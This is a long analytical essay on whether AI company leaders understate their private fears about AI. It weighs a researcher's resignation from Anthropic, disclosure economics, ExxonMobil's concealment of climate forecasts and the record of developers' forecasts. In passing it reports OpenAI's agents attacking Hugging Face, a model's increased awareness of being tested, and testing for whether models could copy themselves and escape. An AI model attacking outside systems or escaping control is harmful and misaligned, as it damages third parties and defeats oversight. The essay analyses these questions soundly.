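In Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, summarised in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

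Executives who choose their words to "sound sensible" may therefore be worrying about a reaction that most people would no longer have. Saying that AI might kill everyone would have sounded strange to most people in 2015, but not in the autumn of 2026. By mid-September, about one American in six was apparently more pessimistic than Hubinger.

### How much weight Coxon's account can bear

Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic. Its employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in the interview. Giving up the shares makes his resignation a costly signal, an act that is believable because it would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it.

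He kept his OpenAI shares, however. When a Stanford professor asked about them in November, he called the stake "blood money" and explained that he liked money. People ridiculed him online, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He didn't say which ones. He has not disclosed how much he holds, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

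His stake in OpenAI could have biased him in either direction, since he would gain if talk of superintelligence made the company look powerful and lose if it led to strict regulation. He had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would probably be terrible for OpenAI's share price. His critics were right that he looked inconsistent, but he openly likes money and still left two months before his shares vested, which makes his statement that he was frightened more believable.

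Coxon could report first-hand what colleagues had told him, but he named none of them and gave no example of an executive who had said one thing to a journalist and something else to him. Even if he was sincere, outsiders need at least one such pair of statements to check his claim that public and private statements differ.

His colleagues' replies are much stronger evidence that staff fear AI than that executives understate this fear in public. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic think AI could cause extinction, and Marks added that senior people worry more. In the passages that reporters quoted, neither said that executives soften their language in the press. Benton's "broadly accurate" might cover that claim, but it is too general to settle the matter. By stating his estimate in public, Hubinger showed that at least one senior researcher doesn't hide his fear.

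Coxon also didn't report any misconduct. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure would make companies do later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. These are the judgements of a thoughtful employee who had spent four months at the company, and people who know it better could reasonably disagree.

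His resignation is no reason to trust his forecasts more. He told AFP in November that recursive self-improvement could lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. His experience with pretraining may help him judge how fast models will improve, but it is much less help in judging whether a more capable model would turn against people. He also said at Stanford that he wasn't sure leaving had been the right decision, and that he might go back.

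Four people are also a small and unrepresentative sample, since employees who aren't worried have less reason to resign or to post about a colleague's resignation. If a company had 3,000 employees and one in twenty feared extinction, that would be 150 people, more than enough to produce one resignation and three supportive replies. The same four statements could also appear if nearly everyone at the company feared extinction.

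An anonymous survey would reveal far more about private views than another resignation. A company could ask every employee for a probability of extinction by a certain date, then publish the response rate and the answers by seniority. Outsiders could compare the leaders' answers with what the leaders tell journalists. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. This shows that Hubinger's figure isn't unusual, but not whether Anthropic's executives privately agree with it.

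### What staff have been free to say

For years, outsiders could learn little from the silence of former OpenAI employees, because the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested shares. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed these terms in May 2024. Altman said that he was embarrassed by the threat to vested shares and had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. That summer, Anthropic said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements.

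Such terms make silence almost useless as evidence. Let $W$ be the event that a former employee is worried and $S$ the event that they say nothing. An outsider should update by

$$\frac{P(W\mid S)}{P(\neg W\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid W)}{P(S\mid \neg W)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(\neg W)}.$$

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a staff member is worried, and that people who aren't worried never speak. If worried people keep quiet half the time, silence lowers that probability to 33%. If speaking could cost them their savings and they keep quiet 95% of the time, silence lowers it only to 49%. Before May 2024, the silence of OpenAI's former staff was therefore little reason to conclude that they were relaxed about its plans.

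Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had substantial private information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were of little help because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers were not yet regulated.

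The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested shares;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

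All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two years later, Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed with a departing colleague under their own names while still working at Anthropic. That is an improvement, but it happened at a different company, and the three are safety researchers, who may be freer to say such things than salespeople or product engineers.

By July 2026, executives as well as other staff at leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support tools that would make it possible to slow AI development deliberately. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) counts more than 1,100 signatories from these companies, and Nolan more than 1,300. According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, they include Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's Jakub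 Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, develop safeguards and strengthen oversight, and that competition made it hard for any company to do this alone.

The number of senior signatories is evidence against the idea that AI leaders hide their concern altogether. But the wording they signed is also an example of what Coxon described. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% could sign a letter about "emerging risks", and so could someone who worries only about hacking. The public learned that more than a thousand insiders wanted an option to slow down, but not how many feared extinction.

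### Altman from 2015 to 2026

A speaker whose statements differ may still be honest. Two statements contradict each other if nobody could believe both at once. They differ in emphasis if the speaker could believe both but they give each audience a different impression. If years passed between the statements, the speaker may have changed their mind, and should then be able to say why.

Altman has the longest public record of any current leader of an AI company, but nobody can tell from it whether he changed his mind about the risk of extinction. He called AI the "greatest threat" in a 2015 blog post and said in late 2023 that he doubted everyone would go extinct. He gave no probability either time. His estimate could have fallen from 40% to 1%, or it could have stayed at 10%, since someone who gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone can consider it the greatest threat and still expect humanity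 to survive.

Sam Altman's position on regulation did reverse. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems, with the power to take licences away. Two years later, when a different Senate committee asked him about requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI, he said it would be disastrous for America's lead. A licence is a form of approval, so he could hardly have held both views at once.

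This might still have been an honest change of mind. Chinese developers had become much stronger competitors by 2025, and he had seen two years of model releases without a catastrophe. But Washington had also become much less keen on regulation, and OpenAI had more to lose from it. An executive can best show that evidence changed their mind by naming the evidence when they announce the new position, and saying what would make them reverse it.

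He changed his position again in 2026. In June he and Pachocki wrote that the world should be able to take coordinated action on AI, including slowing its development when needed. By mid-September, according to The Blaze, he agreed with Amodei and Musk that it was time to pace AI development. His statement with Brockman about human control followed in November. OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave him an obvious new reason this time.

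In the week before Coxon resigned, Altman also told officials from the G20 countries that he thought some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted very quickly, Reporter.gr reports. In a Bloomberg television interview that week, he said the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits and attributed some of the public's unease about AI to this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He could easily believe both, but television viewers who heard only the second remark might have concluded that the main problem with AI was how companies had explained it.

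### One claim, four audiences

A company's statements are easiest to compare when it made them close together and on the same subject. Within one week in May 2023, Altman testified to the Senate, OpenAI released ChatGPT as an iPhone app, and its leaders published an essay about governing superintelligence. OpenAI had no television advertisements then, so the table uses one from its September 2025 campaign. The point of comparison is whether each statement includes the claim that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

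| Form | Date | What OpenAI told its audience |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | 16 May 2023 | AI could go "quite wrong" and cause significant harm to the world. |
| Product page | 18 May 2023 | The ChatGPT app gives instant answers, advice on cooking and travel, and ideas for presents. |
| Essay | 22 May 2023 | Existential risk is possible, so the world can't afford just to react. |
| Advertisement | September 2025 | ChatGPT can help a man cook dinner for a date. |

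The product page and the advertisement don't conflict with the essay, because OpenAI didn't suggest in either that AI would always be harmless.

Altman's Senate testimony is harder to defend. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's sentence from 2015 about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered by talking about jobs. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was. Asked again, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which could happen in many ways.

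All of that was true, and he also suggested that regulators test whether a model could copy itself and escape. But the senator had quoted a sentence about human existence, guessed wrongly what it meant, and could reasonably expect Altman, who wrote it, to correct him. Six days later, Altman and two colleagues used the phrase "existential risk" in the essay, and by the end of the month he had signed the extinction statement. Anyone could read his view on OpenAI's website, but he didn't state it clearly to the people who were asking and had the power to act on it.

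Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that AI companies deliberately mention both risks and benefits in vague terms, so that worried employees, investors and politicians each hear what they want and no statement commits the company to anything. Their main example is Anthropic's June document on recursive self-improvement. In it, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having the option of slowing down or pausing, but news outlets around the world reported that Anthropic was urging a global pause. When CNN asked Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause, he began by saying that Anthropic would keep building.

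The campaigners are right that Anthropic did not call for a pause, but this example doesn't show that it told different audiences different things. In the same interview, Clark went on to talk about easing off the accelerator, and he ended an answer about the dangers with the loss of human control. Favaro and Clark had also explained in the document why they thought a company pausing alone would achieve little. Someone can, without contradiction, want the world to be able to stop AI development, think it shouldn't stop yet, and keep building AI in the meantime. The headlines were still wrong, and a company credited with a position it doesn't hold should correct the mistake as publicly as newspapers made it.

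Their complaint about commitments is stronger. In the document, Anthropic promised to organise discussions about self-improvement and coordination and to publish the results, which it could do without slowing development. Its conditional statement about slowing down alongside rivals didn't specify which rivals, how much they would have to slow or who would verify it. The statement was vague enough for an investor to assume that the condition would never be met and for a worried employee to assume that Anthropic was ready to stop.

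## What silence and candour cost a company's credibility

Readers could assume the worst of a company that makes a promise as vague as Anthropic's, reasoning that it would have been clear if the truth had made it look good. Economists showed in the early 1980s that this inference is sensible for facts that outsiders can eventually check, but outsiders usually can't check a company's private fears.

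### How silence becomes bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that he can't lie about the number, because anyone can open the box later. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. Being vague gains him nothing, so he states the true number. This holds even though Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with these buyers again, which is when he would be most tempted to hide things.

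Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold data about a product but may not falsify it. In equilibrium, his buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, which the paper calls "extreme skepticism", so his best response is to tell them everything.

The same reasoning can apply to AI. Suppose three companies have privately estimated the chance that their systems will cause a catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 25%. Each wants the public to think its estimate is low, and each could prove what its estimate is. The public knows the three estimates but not which company made which.

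| Companies still silent | What the public assumes about each | Who speaks next |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10% and 25% | (2 + 10 + 25) / 3 = 12.3% | The company at 2% |
| 10% and 25% | (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5% | The company at 10% |
| 25% | 25% | Nobody needs to |

The company at 2% has the most to gain from speaking, because the public thinks it is six times as dangerous as it believes itself to be. Once it speaks, the average for the silent companies rises to 17.5%, so the company at 10% looks even worse and speaks too. Everyone then knows that the remaining company is at 25%, whether it speaks or not. The same reasoning applies to any number of companies, because as long as the silent ones have different estimates, at least one is below their average and gains by speaking.

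These companies disclosed voluntarily. If real AI companies were in this position, a law against lying would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

### Why AI companies can stay silent

The example works only if the companies can prove their figures. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to verify. A probability of catastrophe is precise, but outsiders can't check whether the company believes it. Ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't show whether the company's real estimate had been 2% or 25%. All three companies could therefore announce 2%, and the public would go back to assuming 12.3% for each.

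A company may also have no estimate. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyers have to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as the data itself. Suppose that companies can prove their figures after all, but that each has only a 50% chance of having worked one out, and can't prove that it hasn't. Those that have a figure are equally likely to be at 2%, 10% or 25%, and the public assumes the average of 12.3% about a company that has none. Companies at 2% and 10% still gain by speaking. A silent company is then either at 25% or has no estimate, so the public should assume

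$$\frac{\tfrac12\times 12.3\%+\tfrac16\times 25\%}{\tfrac12+\tfrac16}\approx 15.5\%.$$

A company whose estimate is 25% now does much better by keeping quiet, because the public might think it never made an estimate. If 90% of companies had made one, the public would assume about 21.8% for a silent company, so a company would gain less by hiding its estimate. Requiring companies to disclose only whether they have an estimate would therefore help. An auditor could check the answer by asking staff and looking for documents.

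Disclosing an estimate may also hurt a company. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, calls information proprietary if disclosing it could change a firm's future earnings. A company's estimate of catastrophe probably counts, since publishing it could lead to regulation or frighten customers. Suppose disclosure harms each of the three companies as much as if the public thought its risk 8 percentage points higher. The company at 2% still speaks, because the equivalent of 10% is better than the 12.3% the public would assume if all three were silent. But the company at 10% now stays silent, because speaking would be as bad for it as being thought to be at 18%, and the public assumes only 17.5% if it says nothing. So a company that stays silent isn't necessarily hiding the worst figure.

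In both models, everyone agrees on what counts as good news. An AI company, however, may want regulators to think its systems are safe and investors to think they are powerful enough to be dangerous. If sceptics are right that frightening forecasts attract money, an investor could take a company's silence as a sign that its AI is weak, while a regulator could take it as a sign that the AI is dangerous.

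Readers also have limited attention. In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has $N$ pieces of data but the buyer can take in only $k$ of them. The salesman reports the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. A company that ran 50 safety tests and put the best five in its announcement would be doing the same without saying anything false. Readers should assume the other 45 results are no better than the weakest of the five.

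### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a passenger gives a taxi driver an address. But listeners learn very little from cheap talk when the speaker gains by being believed whether or not the statement is true. People suspect AI companies of having this incentive both when the companies sound reassuring and when they sound alarmed.

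A company can get round the problem with a costly signal. In the standard example, which Milgrom takes from the economist Michael Spence, talented workers get more education than less talented ones to show employers that they are talented. For an AI company, let $b$ be what it gains if people believe its warning. Let $c_s$ be the cost of some act to a company that means the warning, and $c_i$ the cost to one that doesn't. The act is convincing if

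$$c_s<b<c_i.$$

Suppose being believed is worth \$1 billion to a company, and postponing a new model would lose it \$2 billion in sales. A company that thinks the model is dangerous might also save \$1.5 billion in expected damages by waiting, so the delay would cost it only \$500 million overall. A company that made up the danger would lose the full \$2 billion, which is more than being believed is worth, so only the sincere company would postpone the model.

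A company's actions can be much stronger evidence of its sincerity than its words. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company means its warnings. If sincere companies issue such warnings 90% of the time and insincere ones 80% of the time, a warning raises that probability only to 53%. If sincere companies postpone a valuable model half the time and insincere ones do so 5% of the time, a postponement raises it to 91%.

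Coxon's forfeited equity was a costly signal of his own beliefs, not his employer's. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which was probably costly as well, but outsiders could infer much less from the delay if the company needed the time anyway, for instance to obtain more chips.

Grossman also considered sellers who can't prove a product's quality but can offer a warranty. Buyers can't easily tell how well a car is made, but they can tell when it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns in full gives them reason to doubt the car's quality. Nobody could collect on a warranty against extinction, but an AI company could offer one against smaller failures that it says are unlikely. If it claims that its agents will hardly ever attack outside systems, it could promise to compensate every victim in full and to withdraw the agents after an attack.

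An auditor could also look for signs of a company's beliefs in its internal documents. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that many studies assume managers' announcements aren't credible without costly signals. Dye instead assumed that managers can make verifiable announcements, and pointed out that managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. If a company tells the public that AI will soon do most of its research, its hiring plans ought to reflect that. If it tells the public that the risks are under control, an auditor could check whether its safety staff have been asking for money to deal with uncontrolled risks.

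### What concealment cost ExxonMobil

ExxonMobil is a well-documented example of a company publicly contradicting its own forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists and managers. Twelve of these documents, dated between 1977 and 2003, together contained 16 projections of future temperature. Twelve of the projections came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academics.

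Supran and colleagues compared each projection with temperatures up to 2019, or until the projection ended, if that was earlier. They counted it as accurate if it didn't differ from the observed warming by a statistically significant amount. By this standard, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure. On average the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C that 18 academic and government models predicted. None of the company's projections suggested that human-caused warming wouldn't happen.

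The company's executives said something different in public. A 1988 internal memo described a strategy of emphasising the uncertainty in the science. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

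ExxonMobil's scientists had also estimated how much carbon the world could still emit while keeping warming below 2°C, which implied that some fossil fuel might have to stay in the ground. As far as Supran and colleagues know, the company didn't tell investors, customers or the public about this limit.

Journalists uncovered the memos in 2015. Cities, counties and states have since filed dozens of lawsuits against ExxonMobil and other companies, and the US Congress and the European Parliament have held hearings. Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits, so they aren't neutral, but others can check their comparison against the same documents and temperature records.

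This shows that concealment can be very damaging once people discover it, but also that discovery can take a long time. Exxon's scientists were warning executives by 1977, and journalists didn't find the memos until 2015. An AI company that expected superintelligence within five years would have little reason to worry about a penalty that might take decades to arrive.

The comparison with AI companies fails because ExxonMobil, like the tobacco companies, publicly cast doubt on evidence of harm, while leading AI companies have warned of harm themselves. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. ExxonMobil's scientists had also recorded their forecasts as temperatures, which made it easy to show that the company's public statements contradicted them. Nobody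 has published similar documents to support Coxon's claim that AI executives are more frightened in private than they sound in the press.

ExxonMobil's silence about the carbon limit is a closer parallel. An AI company that privately estimated a 20% chance of losing control of its systems but published only a vague warning would likewise leave out the number people most needed.

### What candour cost Anthropic

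At a conference in Berkeley in October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, described his fears about AI in a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who is frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light. The child finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark thinks that people who look at today's AI find "true creatures". He complained that some people were spending huge sums to convince the public that AI was just a tool. He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because he could see a path to AI systems designing their successors, although at the time they were improving only "bits of the next AI".

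Clark asked his colleagues in the field to tell far more people what worried them, and then to listen to what those people thought. He also told the public to force AI companies to release information, such as economic data if people were anxious about jobs, or details about misaligned systems if that was their concern.

The day after Clark's essay appeared in his newsletter, Sacks, then a venture capitalist and White House adviser, responded to Clark's post about it. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's interests instead of the public's. Sacks also mainly blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

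Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor Reid Hoffman had defended the company, and that Amodei had rejected the accusations and aligned himself with Vice President Vance. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, summarised the accusation as a claim that talk of AI safety was just a commercial tactic, and called this a convenient line for people who want AI to develop faster.

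It is hard to tell how much of the attack was due to Clark's candour. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that the frustration behind Sacks's post had been building for months. Sacks was also complaining about state regulation, so he might have attacked Anthropic for supporting it even if Clark had never mentioned his fears, though the essay gave him a convenient quotation. Clark's reply emphasised what the company and the administration agreed on, but the attack evidently didn't silence him or Amodei, who both continued to warn about AI in 2026.

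Sacks was right that people shouldn't take an executive's fear as proof of danger. Clark could have said he was afraid whether or not it was true. He also cited evidence that was easier to check. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's published account of the model's tests, reported a jump in signs that the model was aware of its situation. Outsiders can examine those tests and disagree with Clark's interpretation without deciding whether he was really afraid.

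Clark's call for people to force information out of AI companies is better evidence of his sincerity than his fear is, because disclosure rules would burden Anthropic. But a company can profit from a rule that burdens its competitors more, which is what Sacks suspected. Anthropic could make its requests more convincing by supporting rules that apply only to the largest developers, including itself, and exempt the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect.

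### Whether the public trusts AI companies

Most Americans had little trust in AI companies before Clark's speech. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten of the 5,410 US adults polled had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. More than half of the roughly 1,000 AI experts Pew surveyed gave the same answer, so greater knowledge of AI doesn't seem to produce much more trust.

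In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, which used a different question, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The two results can't show whether trust fell between the polls, since a person can have some confidence in a company and still worry that it hasn't done enough. Neither poll measured whether people believe what the companies say about the future. Some respondents may distrust the companies because their warnings sound like marketing, and others because the companies keep building something they call dangerous.

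Companies could improve their credibility by having plans that match their forecasts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In both the July and December 2025 editions, no company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling very powerful AI. The institute pointed out that companies with these grades were openly aiming for AGI or superintelligence.

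The institute has a strong view about what companies should do, and a panel can't give credit for plans it hasn't seen. But the grades fit what Hubinger said nine months after the December edition, that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company in that position might be more believable if it said so itself, because the admission makes it look worse and an insincere company would have less reason to make it.

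No study seems to isolate how disclosure affects trust in an AI company. Hoes and Gilardi came closest with their experiments on headlines about extinction, but they asked participants about the dangers of AI, not whether they trusted the companies. Researchers could randomly show people one of three versions of a company's statement, with a numerical estimate of the risk, a vague warning or no mention of risk, and then ask whether they believed the company's other safety claims. They could also tell half of each group that the company had postponed a profitable model, to test whether people trust a warning more when the company has given up income.

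## How accurate developers' published forecasts have been

Getting companies to publish their expectations would achieve little if those expectations were no better than anyone else's guesses. Comparing companies' past predictions with what happened would test this, but few of the predictions are precise enough to check, and most of those haven't come due.

### What makes a forecast checkable

In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months. He didn't say whose code (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Fortune (2025) reported that he meant all the code produced. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took Amodei to mean code at Anthropic and called this the charitable reading (*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*).

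A checkable forecast needs a date, an event that people can recognise when it happens, a probability, and a judge who doesn't work for the forecaster. The probability matters because "may" could mean 5% or 60%. Amodei gave a date, but no recognisable event, probability or independent judge.

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

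$$B=(p-o)^2.$$

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor. If we treat this as exactly 60%, his Brier score (the squared error of the forecast, where lower is better) will be $(0.6-1)^2=0.16$ if it happens and $(0.6-0)^2=0.36$ if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% would score 0.25 either way, so Clark will do a little better or a little worse than that.

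Neither result would show whether 60% was a sensible estimate. Imagine a rival who said 90%, and would score 0.01 or 0.81. If the true chance is 60%, the rival will beat Clark six times out of ten, although Clark's estimate is exactly right. Clark does better only on average:

$$0.6\times0.16+0.4\times0.36=0.24,\qquad 0.6\times0.01+0.4\times0.81=0.33.$$

After 20 independent forecasts like this one, the person who says 60% would have the better total score about 87% of the time. But an AI company's forecasts aren't independent, because most of them depend on how fast AI improves. They tend to come true or fail together, so outsiders would learn much less from 20 of them.

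### The record so far

Anthropic's dates for powerful AI come from its submission to the White House (Anthropic, 2025) and its web page summarising that submission. Altman set OpenAI's research targets in a livestream, as Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the earlier target. Clark's lower figure, for 2027, comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The table is current to the end of November 2026.

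| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | About 50% of merged code at Anthropic in October 2025 | Redwood Research: probably missed. Amodei: it happened |
| Amodei, March 2025: "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | True for some engineers; "more than 80%" of Anthropic's merged code in its June 2026 document | Anthropic and its staff |
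| Anthropic, March 2025, submission: powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | Not due | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, March 2025, web page: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not due | Nobody named |
| Altman, October 2025: an "intern-level research assistant" | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI |
| Altman, October 2025: a "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not due | Nobody named |
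| OpenAI, November 2025: AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Apparently exceeded | No formal judge |
| Clark, May 2026: "no-human-involved AI R&D", 30% and then at least 60% | 2027 and end of 2028 | Not due | Nobody named |

### Code

Greenblatt based his verdict on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. About seven months after the forecast, he thought AI wrote roughly 90% of the code merged into shared codebases on a minority of Anthropic's teams, and about 50% across the company. Counting single-use scripts would have brought the company-wide share closer to 90%.

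Amodei told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code, Amodei said he meant many teams, "not uniformly". Journalists repeated the first answer. In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "That happened, at least at some places," and named Anthropic as one of them (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, transcript).

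Anthropic's June 2026 figure of "more than 80%" is a share of merged code. The actual share could have been 90% or more, but Anthropic would probably have said so, since its chief executive had predicted 90%. His forecast was therefore probably still unmet 15 months after he made it, if "code written" has its usual meaning.

His forecast for March 2026 can't be judged right or wrong, because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all the code by then. A Fortune photo caption left out the "may". Some engineers had reached that point before then. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool and is not a typical programmer, said in January that he had written no code himself for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

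Across the whole software industry, the 90% forecast missed by far more. After six months, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI had produced about 40% of all code and only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the gap between the forecast and these estimates is very large. A government that had planned around Amodei's forecast would have been roughly right about Anthropic, to within a year, but badly wrong about most other employers of programmers.

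The forecast was also about a measure of limited importance, the share of code written by AI. Greenblatt guessed that even at 90%, AI would less than double engineers' productivity, partly because it makes low-value code so easy to produce. In his interview with Patel, Amodei himself called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" and made a more demanding forecast, that AI would be able to handle coding from end to end within one or two years.

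### Powerful AI

Anthropic stated its forecast of powerful AI more firmly in shorter texts. In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic wrote that it "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. On its web page, which cites the essay, Anthropic wrote that it "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Greenblatt of Redwood Research quoted the web page's wording when he examined the forecast in November 2025.

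On the first page of the submission, Anthropic also wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", a period that ends in January 2029. Officials who read both the submission and the web page could have inferred a deadline almost two years later than those who read only the web page. By contrast, Anthropic's projection that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027 is easy to check, and the only thing missing is a probability.

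Greenblatt tried to make the forecast testable. He reasoned that powerful AI, as Anthropic describes it, should be able to do AI research without human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company in most fields, and automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the forecast as false. He gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic had published no probability, so he assumed it meant about 50%.

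The result will be lopsided evidence. An outsider who trusts Anthropic and Greenblatt equally beforehand should, if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, put the chance that Greenblatt had the better forecast at

$$\frac{0.94}{0.94+0.50}\approx 65\%.$$

If it does arrive, this falls to $0.06/(0.06+0.50)$, or about 11%. A miss would modestly damage Anthropic's credibility as a forecaster, while a success would greatly improve it.

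Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had given no intermediate milestones, so he worked out some that would fit its forecast. In his version, AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, and could do practically all their work by December. In September, people at OpenAI still had to step in during most of the longer tasks its agents completed, which suggests that at least one leading developer was well behind this schedule.

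But Greenblatt's alternative forecast was too slow in one respect. He relied on a trend in METR's tests, which implied that AI would succeed 80% of the time at three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026. METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached this level by 8 May.

### OpenAI's research targets

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that "according to our measurements" it had its automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

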